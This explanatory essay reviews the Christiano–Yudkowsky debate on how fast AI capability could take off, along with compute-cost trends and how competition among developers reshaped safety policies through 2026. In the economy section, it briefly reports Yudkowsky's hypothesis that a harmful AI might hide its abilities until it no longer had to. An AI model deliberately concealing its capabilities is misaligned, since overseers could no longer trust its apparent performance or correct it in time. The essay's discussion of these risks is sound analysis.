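Yudkowsky mainly objected to the second step of Christiano's argument, that a slightly weaker AI would be almost as useful. He accepted that precursors always exist, but argued that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the impact. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth of its transactions. He also pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower.

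Yudkowsky's most exact example was a nuclear pile, in which the number of neutrons is multiplied by a constant factor each generation. If a pile starts with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations it has about 45 if the factor is 0.999 and about 22 billion if it is 1.001, although the two factors differ by only about 0.2 percent. Yudkowsky thought that AI improving itself could cross a similar threshold, with each improvement producing less than one further improvement until, suddenly, it produced more than one.

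Christiano replied that the time an AI would need to improve itself explosively would fall year by year, and guessed that it might halve each year. An AI that could do it in a day would then come years after one that needed a month, and the earlier one would already have started the process. Yudkowsky doubted that the time would fall so steadily, and expected it to drop from "never" to something short. Cotra suggested that they disagreed about how long it would be when it first became finite, with Christiano expecting it to be long and Yudkowsky expecting it to be short. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

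Astral Codex Ten sided with Christiano because nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. Human researchers keep making discoveries without getting any smarter, so AI is already improving, and a programming assistant that speeds them up slightly already contributes to that improvement. A sudden explosion would require a gap in which better AI added nothing to research, followed by a system that could do all of it. Such a gap is possible, but anyone who predicts one has to give a reason to expect it.

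### AlphaGo

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was an example of a jump in AI progress. The program, made by the company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, sooner than many people had expected. It mostly combined existing techniques and added little that was new, but it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

Christiano tried to estimate how far DeepMind's Go program was ahead of the earlier trend. He reckoned that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year in Elo ratings, which are calculated from the results of games. DeepMind rated its strongest later version about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five, which put the program eleven years ahead of schedule. Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware, and some more because ratings based on a program's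 games against itself exaggerate differences in strength. His initial estimate had been roughly five years, and after these calculations he settled on about ten.

A ten-year leap is a serious exception by the earlier standard for gradualness, though DeepMind spread it over several versions. Christiano defended the claim by arguing that hardly anyone had been trying. Individual programmers had written most Go software, while DeepMind had a large team and its parent company's chips. A field should advance quickly when spending on it goes from very little to a lot. He expected such leaps to become rare as spending on AI rose, because large laboratories would already have made the easy improvements.

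Yudkowsky suspected hindsight, because he did not remember anyone in the field announcing a year beforehand that the Go champions were about to lose. Christiano pointed out that his graph of earlier Go progress dated from 2014, and Shulman said that he had used this kind of analysis to bet on AlphaGo before its most famous match. One successful bet is a short track record, but it was a forecast made in advance, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could point to an advance forecast of his own.

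In 2025, Google DeepMind adopted a version of Christiano's view as an assumption for its safety planning. It did not expect large jumps in general capability without similarly large increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort. This version is easier to defend than a claim about how many years the change would take. AlphaGo might fit it, given how much DeepMind spent. A takeoff lasting a few months might also fit, if AI was doing the research and had greatly increased the effective research effort.

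Yudkowsky's deeper worry was that heavy spending would go to the wrong designs. When the Wright brothers flew, the world was investing a great deal in transport, but little of it in anything like their machine. Similarly, trillions of dollars could go into AI while a small group spent a billion on an odd design that nobody else had spent a hundred million on. Christiano's forecast implies that such valuable secrets are rare, but Yudkowsky thought they were common in the history of technology.

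Shulman answered with a survey of past technologies by AI Impacts, which had looked for unusually large jumps in measures such as the sizes of ships and bridges. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case of such a jump. In software, he said, ratings in games and scores on fixed benchmarks did not often gain ten years' progress in a single year, and progress was smoother still on measures that large industries cared about. He could accept an intelligence explosion, but he thought a huge jump from a single new algorithm, just as the explosion was starting, would be a separate and very unlikely event.

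Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling. He argued that the length of bridges has no bearing on whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason like a scientist, which is a fact about computer science. Cotra replied that AI Impacts was asking a more general question about how often a clever idea greatly improves something that people are already spending heavily to improve. That makes the survey relevant to AI, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that improves itself, because bridges don't help design later bridges.

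### Chimpanzees and people

Both sides thought human evolution was the best argument for a sudden jump in AI capability. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. If AI follows the same course, it may remain a curiosity for decades and then, after one modest change, become far more capable than anything before it.

Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for scientific ability, so a small change could greatly increase abilities that had not previously been rewarded. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years but sells almost nothing until it remembers to open a sales department, and then sells millions. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start and would not overlook such an easy gain.

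Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not select people for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for abilities such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, which turned out to be enough to build a reactor. He concluded that a small change in design must be able to open up a very wide range of tasks at once. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticised Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but he considered the arguments speculative and became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

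Yudkowsky then asked why elephants, whose brains are larger than ours, hadn't become intelligent first if size was what mattered. Shulman replied that an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but that 98% of them are in the cerebellum, where they seem to help control its complicated trunk. The human cortex has about three times as many neurons as the elephant's. That fits the view that people are largely a scaled-up version of other primates.

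Yudkowsky did not insist that a major innovation had occurred between chimpanzees and humans, but he was surer that one had occurred somewhere between dinosaurs and primates. Cotra asked why the equivalent in AI should then lie in the future, when it might have been the invention of neural networks decades ago. Her question considerably weakens the evolutionary example. With only one case of human-level intelligence to study, neither side could show which AI system corresponded to the chimpanzee.

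### An economy that stays on trend

Christiano expected warning signs in the economy. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone died. He thought most of the economy could not adopt improvements from a moderately intelligent machine. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, with the remaining delay due to getting permission to sell it, and that cars able to drive themselves in 99% of situations were almost worthless without cities designed for them. He also expected developers' prototypes to be well ahead of anything on sale, and thought an AI that intended harm might hide its abilities until it no longer had to.

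Shulman looked for sectors of the American economy where the law would not block AI. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and companies were free to build robotic factories. Finance was worth over a trillion, and restaurants, shops and hotels together about another trillion. Software was worth close to half a trillion, and the law barely regulated how people wrote it. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice. Christiano added solar panels, mining equipment and data centres, and thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build things.

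Shulman and Christiano had the better case on regulation, because they could name industries that AI could legally enter, while Yudkowsky's examples came mainly from housing and medicine, two of the hardest to enter. But AI will not necessarily enter a large market quickly just because the law allows it. Yudkowsky noted that cutting Amazon's warehouse costs to a tenth would not let it ship ten times as much.

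He also conceded enough to make his forecast difficult to test. He would not be shocked by widespread self-driving cars, far better programming assistants, or AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry. If AI clearly caused 10% growth in one year, he would say that events were starting to look like Christiano's forecast, but this would not contradict his own view. His view was also consistent with growth never rising, which was the outcome he expected.

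### Why output can be the wrong thing to watch

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70%, objected to using world output to date the arrival of transformative AI or to measure how suddenly it came. People who worry about AI want to know when they will lose the chance to prevent a disaster. That could happen because of what AI does in research, politics or war, while output has barely changed. He also pointed out that, by Christiano's test, if human-level AI arrives in 2030, the economy should be doubling in 2029 and should already have doubled over the few years before that. Anybody who expects AI that soon must either expect an extraordinary boom almost immediately or give up the test.

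Simple arithmetic makes even a smooth takeoff show up late in output. Suppose people produce a constant 100 units a year, while AI produces 1 unit in the first year and triples its output every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 103 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 109 | 6% |
| 3 | 100 | 27 | 127 | 17% |
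| 4 | 100 | 81 | 181 | 43% |
| 5 | 100 | 243 | 343 | 90% |
| 6 | 100 | 729 | 829 | 142% |

AI's output triples in every one of these years. In the first, an economist could mistake its contribution for an ordinary recovery, and in the sixth, the whole economy more than doubles. Total output grows at close to the rate of its larger part, so its growth stays near the human rate for years and then moves toward AI's. Christiano himself made the same point, that when two quantities cross and one is growing faster, the growth of their sum changes rather quickly.

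The example also shows that his test measures how fast growth accelerates, not whether it is smooth, so an entirely continuous takeoff can fail it. If AI output keeps rising at this rate between the yearly figures, the first one-year doubling begins after 4.19 years, when the total is 200, and the first four-year doubling ends after 4.21 years. The takeoff therefore fails the test by about eight days. If human output grows by 3% a year, the takeoff passes by about two months. If human output stays constant but AI output quadruples every year, the takeoff fails by six months, still without a jump.

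The way statisticians add up output creates a further problem. One reader of the debate imagined AI making half of the goods in a typical basket much cheaper while barely changing the price of the other half. If the basket costs $100 and half of it becomes ten times cheaper, it now costs $55. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. The technology in the second case is a thousand times better, but output statistics would barely reflect the difference.

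In Yudkowsky's own example, computer manufacturing makes up 2.5% of world output and then quadruples. World output rises by only 7.5%, though he would regard the fourfold increase in computing as an important part of a takeoff.

Christiano thought his case could rest on measures other than output. He was willing to predict smooth progress in the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does or its score on any benchmark in use, and he invited Yudkowsky to propose a better measure. Yudkowsky replied that smooth curves existed, but nobody knew which point on them corresponded to an ability that mattered. Alexander later illustrated this with the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year.

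### What each side expected beforehand

Christiano estimated that research and development spending was around $100 billion a year for computer hardware and $10 billion for AI, and he expected something more like trillions before the end. He thought Google and its peers might grow to between 10% and 20% of the American economy. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI research leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, because that would leave no time for the intermediate systems.

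He expected this spending to affect prices. Asked what he meant by things getting crazy, he described a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, with buyers "bidding up prices of inputs crazily". No earlier forecaster had come so close to the price claim. But he was describing a late stage, and did not say that the rent on a given chip would rise. For the next few years, he expected the cost of computing to fall. He estimated that Nvidia was selling GPUs for about ten times what they cost to make, and expected competitors to erode that margin, though more expensive silicon would offset part of the fall. He also expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Shulman expected the use of AI chips to keep growing enormously, and acknowledged that other producers might displace Nvidia.

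Yudkowsky had no competing forecast for chips. He could imagine vast numbers of them running profitable products on the fringes of the economy while everything else went on as before, so he would not have seen rising demand for hardware as a warning of anything in particular.

The two views also implied different kinds of competition. Christiano expected many developers to have similar systems, because he thought it would be hard to get far ahead of rivals who were spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky thought that one project could find something the others had missed. In the gradual case, according to Astral Codex Ten, ordinary political and commercial rivalry largely decides the outcome, and governments have time to step in. In the sudden case, whoever has the first such AI controls what happens, and safety research has to be ready before anyone can test it on that AI.

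Gradual change is not obviously safer than a sudden takeoff. Christiano warned that people would have only a few years to act, and one commentator quoted in Astral Codex Ten found his scenario more frightening in some ways, because any careful plan would be out of date before anyone could carry it out. Gradual change could also produce several powerful AIs from different developers, and a cautious developer's system would have to compete with those of reckless developers. The claim about an AI race therefore fits Christiano's forecast at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

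Forecasters on Metaculus still leaned towards Christiano after the debate, but their estimated chance that his test would favour him fell by about 4% to 69%. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had hoped to settle more of the dispute with bets. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people like Christiano, without saying in advance what he himself expected. Christiano offered a forecast for Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, of less than $10 million a year at first, doubling every year. Yudkowsky said he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else", but he was reluctant to bet on the future at all. He would not have been very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two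 and many programmers adopted it. Months later they agreed to bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025.

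## 2012 to 2022: spending on AI hardware rose while computing got cheaper

Christiano expected spending on AI to grow a great deal before it pushed up the price of computing, and that is roughly what happened in the decade to 2022. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made large neural networks popular, on two graphics cards. By 2020 training GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, cost several million dollars. Computing for AI got cheaper over the same years, though more slowly than in earlier decades. Graphics card prices jumped in 2021, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

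### When demand for AI raises hardware prices

A company wants a GPU only for what it helps produce, which economists call derived demand. The most the company will pay for an hour of the chip's time is therefore the income from that hour minus its other costs. If a chip earns $3 an hour after other costs by answering customers' questions, the company will rent it for $2.50 but not for $3.50. If better software raises those earnings to $6, as in Patel's argument, the company can outbid everyone whose use of the chip is still worth $3.

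Whether the price rises much depends on how readily sellers can supply more and how readily buyers give up. A standard approximation is:

price growth ≈ (demand growth − supply growth) / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Demand growth is how much more computing buyers would want if the price stayed the same. Supply growth is how much more sellers would offer at that same price, because of new factories or better chips. The elasticities describe what happens when the price changes. If it rises by 1%, the supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut back. Here are some invented cases:

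| | Demand growth | Supply growth | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, factories full | 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 | +20% |
| Long run, time to build factories | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1 | +5% |
| Long run, with much better chips | 30% | 40% | 3 | 1 | −2.5% |

In the short run, demand grows 20 percentage points more than supply. Each 1% price increase raises the supply of computing by 0.2% and reduces demand by 0.8%, which closes one point of the gap, so the price has to rise by about 20% (exactly 18% with compounding). Over several years, sellers can build factories and buyers can find substitutes, so each 1% increase closes four points and the same gap raises the price by only 5%. If engineers also learn to get far more computing out of each factory, the price falls even though demand is growing by 30% a year.

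How long the short run lasts depends on how much hardware a buyer needs. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent up to about $30 million worth of GPUs almost at once, but that buying tens of thousands takes around half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. In the 2010s even the largest AI projects needed little enough hardware that they could expand quickly, without waiting for anyone to build anything.

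AI also has to be a large part of the market before its growth can move the price. If AI developers buy 2% of all GPUs, doubling their orders raises total demand by 2%, compared with 50% if they buy half. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimated that Nvidia was selling about 75 million GPUs a year. Most GPUs went into personal computers, gaming and cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia and Microsoft trained Megatron-Turing, one of the largest language models of 2021, on 4,480 GPUs, or about one for every 17,000 that Nvidia sold in a year. No single training run could therefore have had much effect on the price. The comparison does understate AI's share of the market, because there were many smaller projects and data-centre chips were more expensive than most.

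### Compute that doubled every few months

Evidence of rapidly growing spending was public by May 2018. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Under Moore's Law it would have grown sevenfold. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's detailed analysis behind those figures, attributed the growth more to spending than to better chips. People kept finding ways to train one system on more chips at once, and remained willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI's researchers thought such growth could continue for several more years, though they acknowledged that cost would eventually limit it.

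Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, tried to work out when. He put the cost of the largest project, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. He supposed that the American government might spend at most 1% of national output on a single project, as it once had on the atomic bomb, which came to $200 billion. That is 20,000 times as much, or a little over four tenfold increases. Compute was growing tenfold every year, while hardware took between four and twelve years to become ten times cheaper. Carey reckoned that each tenfold increase in cost would therefore take 1.1 to 1.4 years, and that the government would reach its limit in five or six. (He made a small slip in combining the two rates, and correcting it brings the limit forward by up to six months.)

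A private company willing to spend $20 billion would have to stop about a year earlier. Even specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years, a prediction Carey called bold.

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, they had been overestimating how much each unit of it achieved. Other fields treat rapidly rising research budgets as a bad sign. Drug companies, for instance, worry that they spend more and more without finding new medicines any faster. OpenAI had presented its compute figures as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems, but Garfinkel thought they could just as easily mean that progress would soon slow down.

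In January 2022, Lohn and Musser calculated that if the trend held, the largest training run should already cost more than $450 million, and that by June 2026 one run would cost more than the entire output of the United States. Even if the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

CSET's *AI and Compute* also compared the trend with the number of chips in existence. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. Having ten times as many chips as estimated would delay that point by only a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that future progress would come far more from efficiency and from systems tailored to particular uses than from massive increases in compute.

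They were right that growth at that rate could not last. Epoch AI reports evidence that it was already slowing when OpenAI published. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days in 2017, and GPT-3 used about 3,640 in 2020, only twice as much. A petaflop/s-day is what a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted until GPT-3, but their figure of 600,000-fold growth in compute since AlexNet works out at a doubling about every five months.

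Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* now puts growth in compute at 4.4 times a year since 2010, a doubling roughly every six months, and attributes most of it to increased spending. Over four years, that rate multiplies compute by about 375, compared with 10,000 at OpenAI's rate of ten times a year.

The critics were less successful in predicting what came next, as developers kept making massive increases in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts recent growth in training compute for the leading language models at five times a year. The organization estimates that training Grok 4, a later model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Developers could afford these increases partly because growth had slowed before they ran out of money.

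Cottier and Rahman (2024) reported in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* that the dollar cost of the largest training runs was growing at that rate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive run to date, which rise from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026. That is still far below the $20 billion that Carey thought a company might spend.

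### What Cotra assumed

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when someone could afford to train AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She expected spending on the most expensive training run to rise quickly to about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years, up to a maximum of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She also assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years.

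Judging by the costs on Poleg's chart, $1 billion was somewhat too high for 2025, but it was far closer than an extrapolation of OpenAI's trend. Even at Carey's slower rate of increase, the cost of a run would have risen from his figure of $10 million in 2018 to about $1 trillion by 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with later data and finds her close on spending and the price of computing. Her large error was in estimating how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given result.

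Cotra foresaw much of the growth in spending while assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper. This is a problem for the price claim, because it means someone could have predicted that developers would spend heavily without expecting any warning from prices. OpenAI and Carey did not predict rising prices either.

### Why computing still got cheaper

Lohn and Musser cite estimates that price-performance has doubled about every 2.3 years on average since the 1940s, but only every three to five years in the decade before they wrote. At that slower pace, computing becomes four to ten times cheaper in ten years.

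Computing kept getting cheaper for AI even while the price of a standard calculation, which uses 32 binary digits for each number, barely changed. Google charged $2.48 an hour for Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, and $2.94 for the A100, which came out in 2020. Lohn and Musser found that the newer chip did only 5% more standard calculations per dollar. But neural networks can often work with fewer digits. GPT-3 used 16, which takes half the memory and runs faster. By using fewer digits, Nvidia had made its newest chips train AI two to three times as fast as those of 2017.

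Differences in numerical precision make published trends hard to compare. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on LessWrong, lists an H100 at $30,603 that does 1,979 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Counting the 8-bit operations instead of the 16-bit ones therefore doubles the chip's price-performance. The post extends a curve that begins in 1900 and argues that the doubling time has fallen below a year.

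One reader, a former chip designer, replied that progress was slowing. By his estimate, computing became a hundred times cheaper in the six years after 1997, but the next hundredfold improvement took nine years and the one after that took eleven. Even in those last eleven years, the amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled every 20 months. Estimates of the doubling time run from under one year to five years, but almost all of them show improvement.

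Epoch AI's figures provide only a rough check, because the compute and cost series cover different sets of models. If compute grew 4.4-fold a year while the cost of training grew 2.8-fold, equivalent to doubling every eight months, each dollar bought about 55% more compute every year.

Computing got cheaper partly because chips improved and partly because AI developers could draw on an industry that had grown up to serve other customers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games. Drawing game graphics and training neural networks both take a huge amount of arithmetic, so AI developers could use much the same chips. Factories can also switch between chip designs, which let manufacturers move capacity to GPUs from other products,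 such as phone chips. In the formula's terms, the supply of AI chips was very elastic as long as AI was a small customer of a large industry.

This was a kind of hardware overhang, but it consisted mostly of capacity to make chips rather than idle machines, so developers drew on it over years. They could do this only once, because when AI already uses most of the suitable factories, supply can grow only as fast as companies build new ones. Second Thoughts argues that the industry was approaching that point in 2026.

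### The GPU shortage of 2020 to 2022

When Lohn and Musser published their report, GPUs were selling for two or three times their retail prices. They warned that the price of computing might rise instead of falling, because demand was outpacing supply. Their warning was close to the price claim, and it already seemed to be coming true.

But the shortage had other causes. During the pandemic, people stuck at home bought more computers and games consoles while factories and shipping ran into delays. Cryptocurrency prices also soared, and anyone with a gaming GPU could earn money by mining ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Lohn and Musser mention that the chip shortage was holding up cars, iPhones, PlayStations and Xboxes, which demand for AI could hardly explain. GPU prices fell during 2022 as cryptocurrencies crashed, and in September Ethereum stopped using mining.

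Rental prices would have been a better guide to AI demand than the price of graphics cards. Lohn and Musser noted that Amazon's prices for renting GPUs had stayed constant since at least 2017, and Google's since at least 2019. If AI developers had been bidding against each other for scarce computing, these prices should have risen. The evidence is imperfect because these were list prices, and a cloud company that runs short may make customers wait instead of charging them more. Still, it was available at the time and suggested that something other than AI was driving up the price of graphics cards.

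At least one forecaster on Metaculus correctly judged in 2022 that the price-performance of GPUs had barely improved for a couple of years because of severe shortages, and that the problem would pass.

GPU prices respond to total demand, so they don't show which buyers caused a change. Suppose miners buy 15% of all GPUs and AI developers buy 5%, and both groups double their orders. Total demand then rises by 20%, and three-quarters of the increase comes from mining. A price rise can therefore overstate growth in AI, and a collapse in mining can easily hide it. Someone who had used graphics card prices as a warning sign would have worried in 2021 and relaxed in the autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT set off the largest rise in demand for AI hardware up to that time.

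### What an observer could have inferred in 2022

An observer could have known that spending was growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that training compute was doubling every six months, and most of that growth came from developers paying for more chips. It was reasonable to expect, as Lohn and Musser warned, that AI would become very expensive and end up in the hands of a few rich companies.

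A race would have been harder to infer. The sums were still tiny for the companies involved. Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million to train, which was about 1/3,600 of what Google's research budget had already been in 2017 ($16.6 billion). A company could spend that share of its research budget out of curiosity. OpenAI had also found that more compute improved results fairly predictably, at least in many areas, so even a developer with no rivals would have had a good reason to keep buying more.

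The public record was also out of date in early 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year, but an observer would have concluded that spending was levelling off. In January, CSET could find only two models since GPT-3 that marked a major increase in size, and it suggested that OpenAI had put off GPT-4 to work on products such as Codex.

Checking prices would not have corrected the mistake. Cloud rents were flat, and graphics card prices rose and fell with cryptocurrency. Even an all-out race between AI developers might not have noticeably changed either, because the developers were still buying too small a share of the world's chips.

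## 2015 to 2026: how competition between developers became visible

There was no sign of a race in chip prices before 2022, but OpenAI's founders had been writing to each other about one since 2015. Most of these messages were private until 2024, when many became public through a lawsuit between two of the founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces them, and OpenAI has published some itself.

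In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world through a non-profit. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

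The public announcement that December was less combative. OpenAI (2015) described a non-profit that would collaborate freely and put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests, and did not mention Google. Greg Brockman, another founder, had told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group. Musk replied that they should announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". OpenAI announced $1 billion and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

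On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired. The next day OpenAI raised its founding staff's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would lose to it without the best people in the world.

These emails support the weaker reading of the race claim, since each side was reacting to the other within a day. They contain less about cutting corners on safety. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted that publishing everything could help a reckless group build an unsafe AI if progress was very sudden. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but wrote that until then sharing everything was right, at least for recruitment.

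### Founding a rival to make AI safer

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

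OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to qualify. It also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It was therefore committed to competing hard until it judged that a careful rival was about to win.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited this promise as a way to keep the company's incentives sound. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat it. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not specify what would trigger such a period or discuss ceasing to compete.

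Anthropic began with a similar worry about OpenAI. According to Fortune, Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2020 partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises an account by Altman's biographer, Keach Hagey, who found plenty of evidence for that motive but also personal slights and power struggles.

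Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or countries deployed AI they could not trust. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that Amodei's solution was a "race to the top", which meant competing in a way that would push rivals to improve their safety too. A critic's post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that they would release only second-best models. Anthropic later described its releases as advancing the frontier.

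Early theorists mostly expected developers to race for money, power or national security. OpenAI and Anthropic show that people may also join a race because they distrust whoever is ahead. Anyone who expects AI to be dangerous and thinks it can't be stopped has a reason to start a company, and each new company gives the others more reason to hurry.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had let only limited groups try it. Jennifer Elias of CNBC reported that in mid-December Google executives told staff the company was moving more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose.

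About a week later, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams to build AI products. In January 2023 Grant described a presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, and its head, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

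This is good evidence that competition reduced caution, because Google already had the technology before ChatGPT, and the change was that it now had a competitor. But the caution it gave up was mainly about false or offensive answers and damage to its reputation, so this doesn't show that Google would have treated a risk of catastrophe the same way.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, published an open letter describing "an out-of-control race". The letter called on all developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Musk signed the letter, although he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI,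 earlier in March.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, cost far less to use, and was free to download. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. Altman wrote that a new competitor was "invigorating" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but he had already said that it was a couple of weeks away, so DeepSeek may not have changed the schedule much.

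A clearer sign of pressure on safety work came that April, when Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangers, after allowing months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both could be true, and shorter tests are not necessarily worse, but the testers' complaints that they needed more time are evidence that these were.

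### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Developers have also written competition into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to manage severe risks. It said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind had written in February that its adoption of its safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

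In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause may not survive. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

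Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, to halt training if it could not make sufficiently capable models safe. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because earlier versions of the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key promises if other developers were not keeping similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a staff member who led the rewrite.

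In place of the old commitment, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out what the company will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines mainly by whether they could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
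| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though it "will not necessarily delay" |

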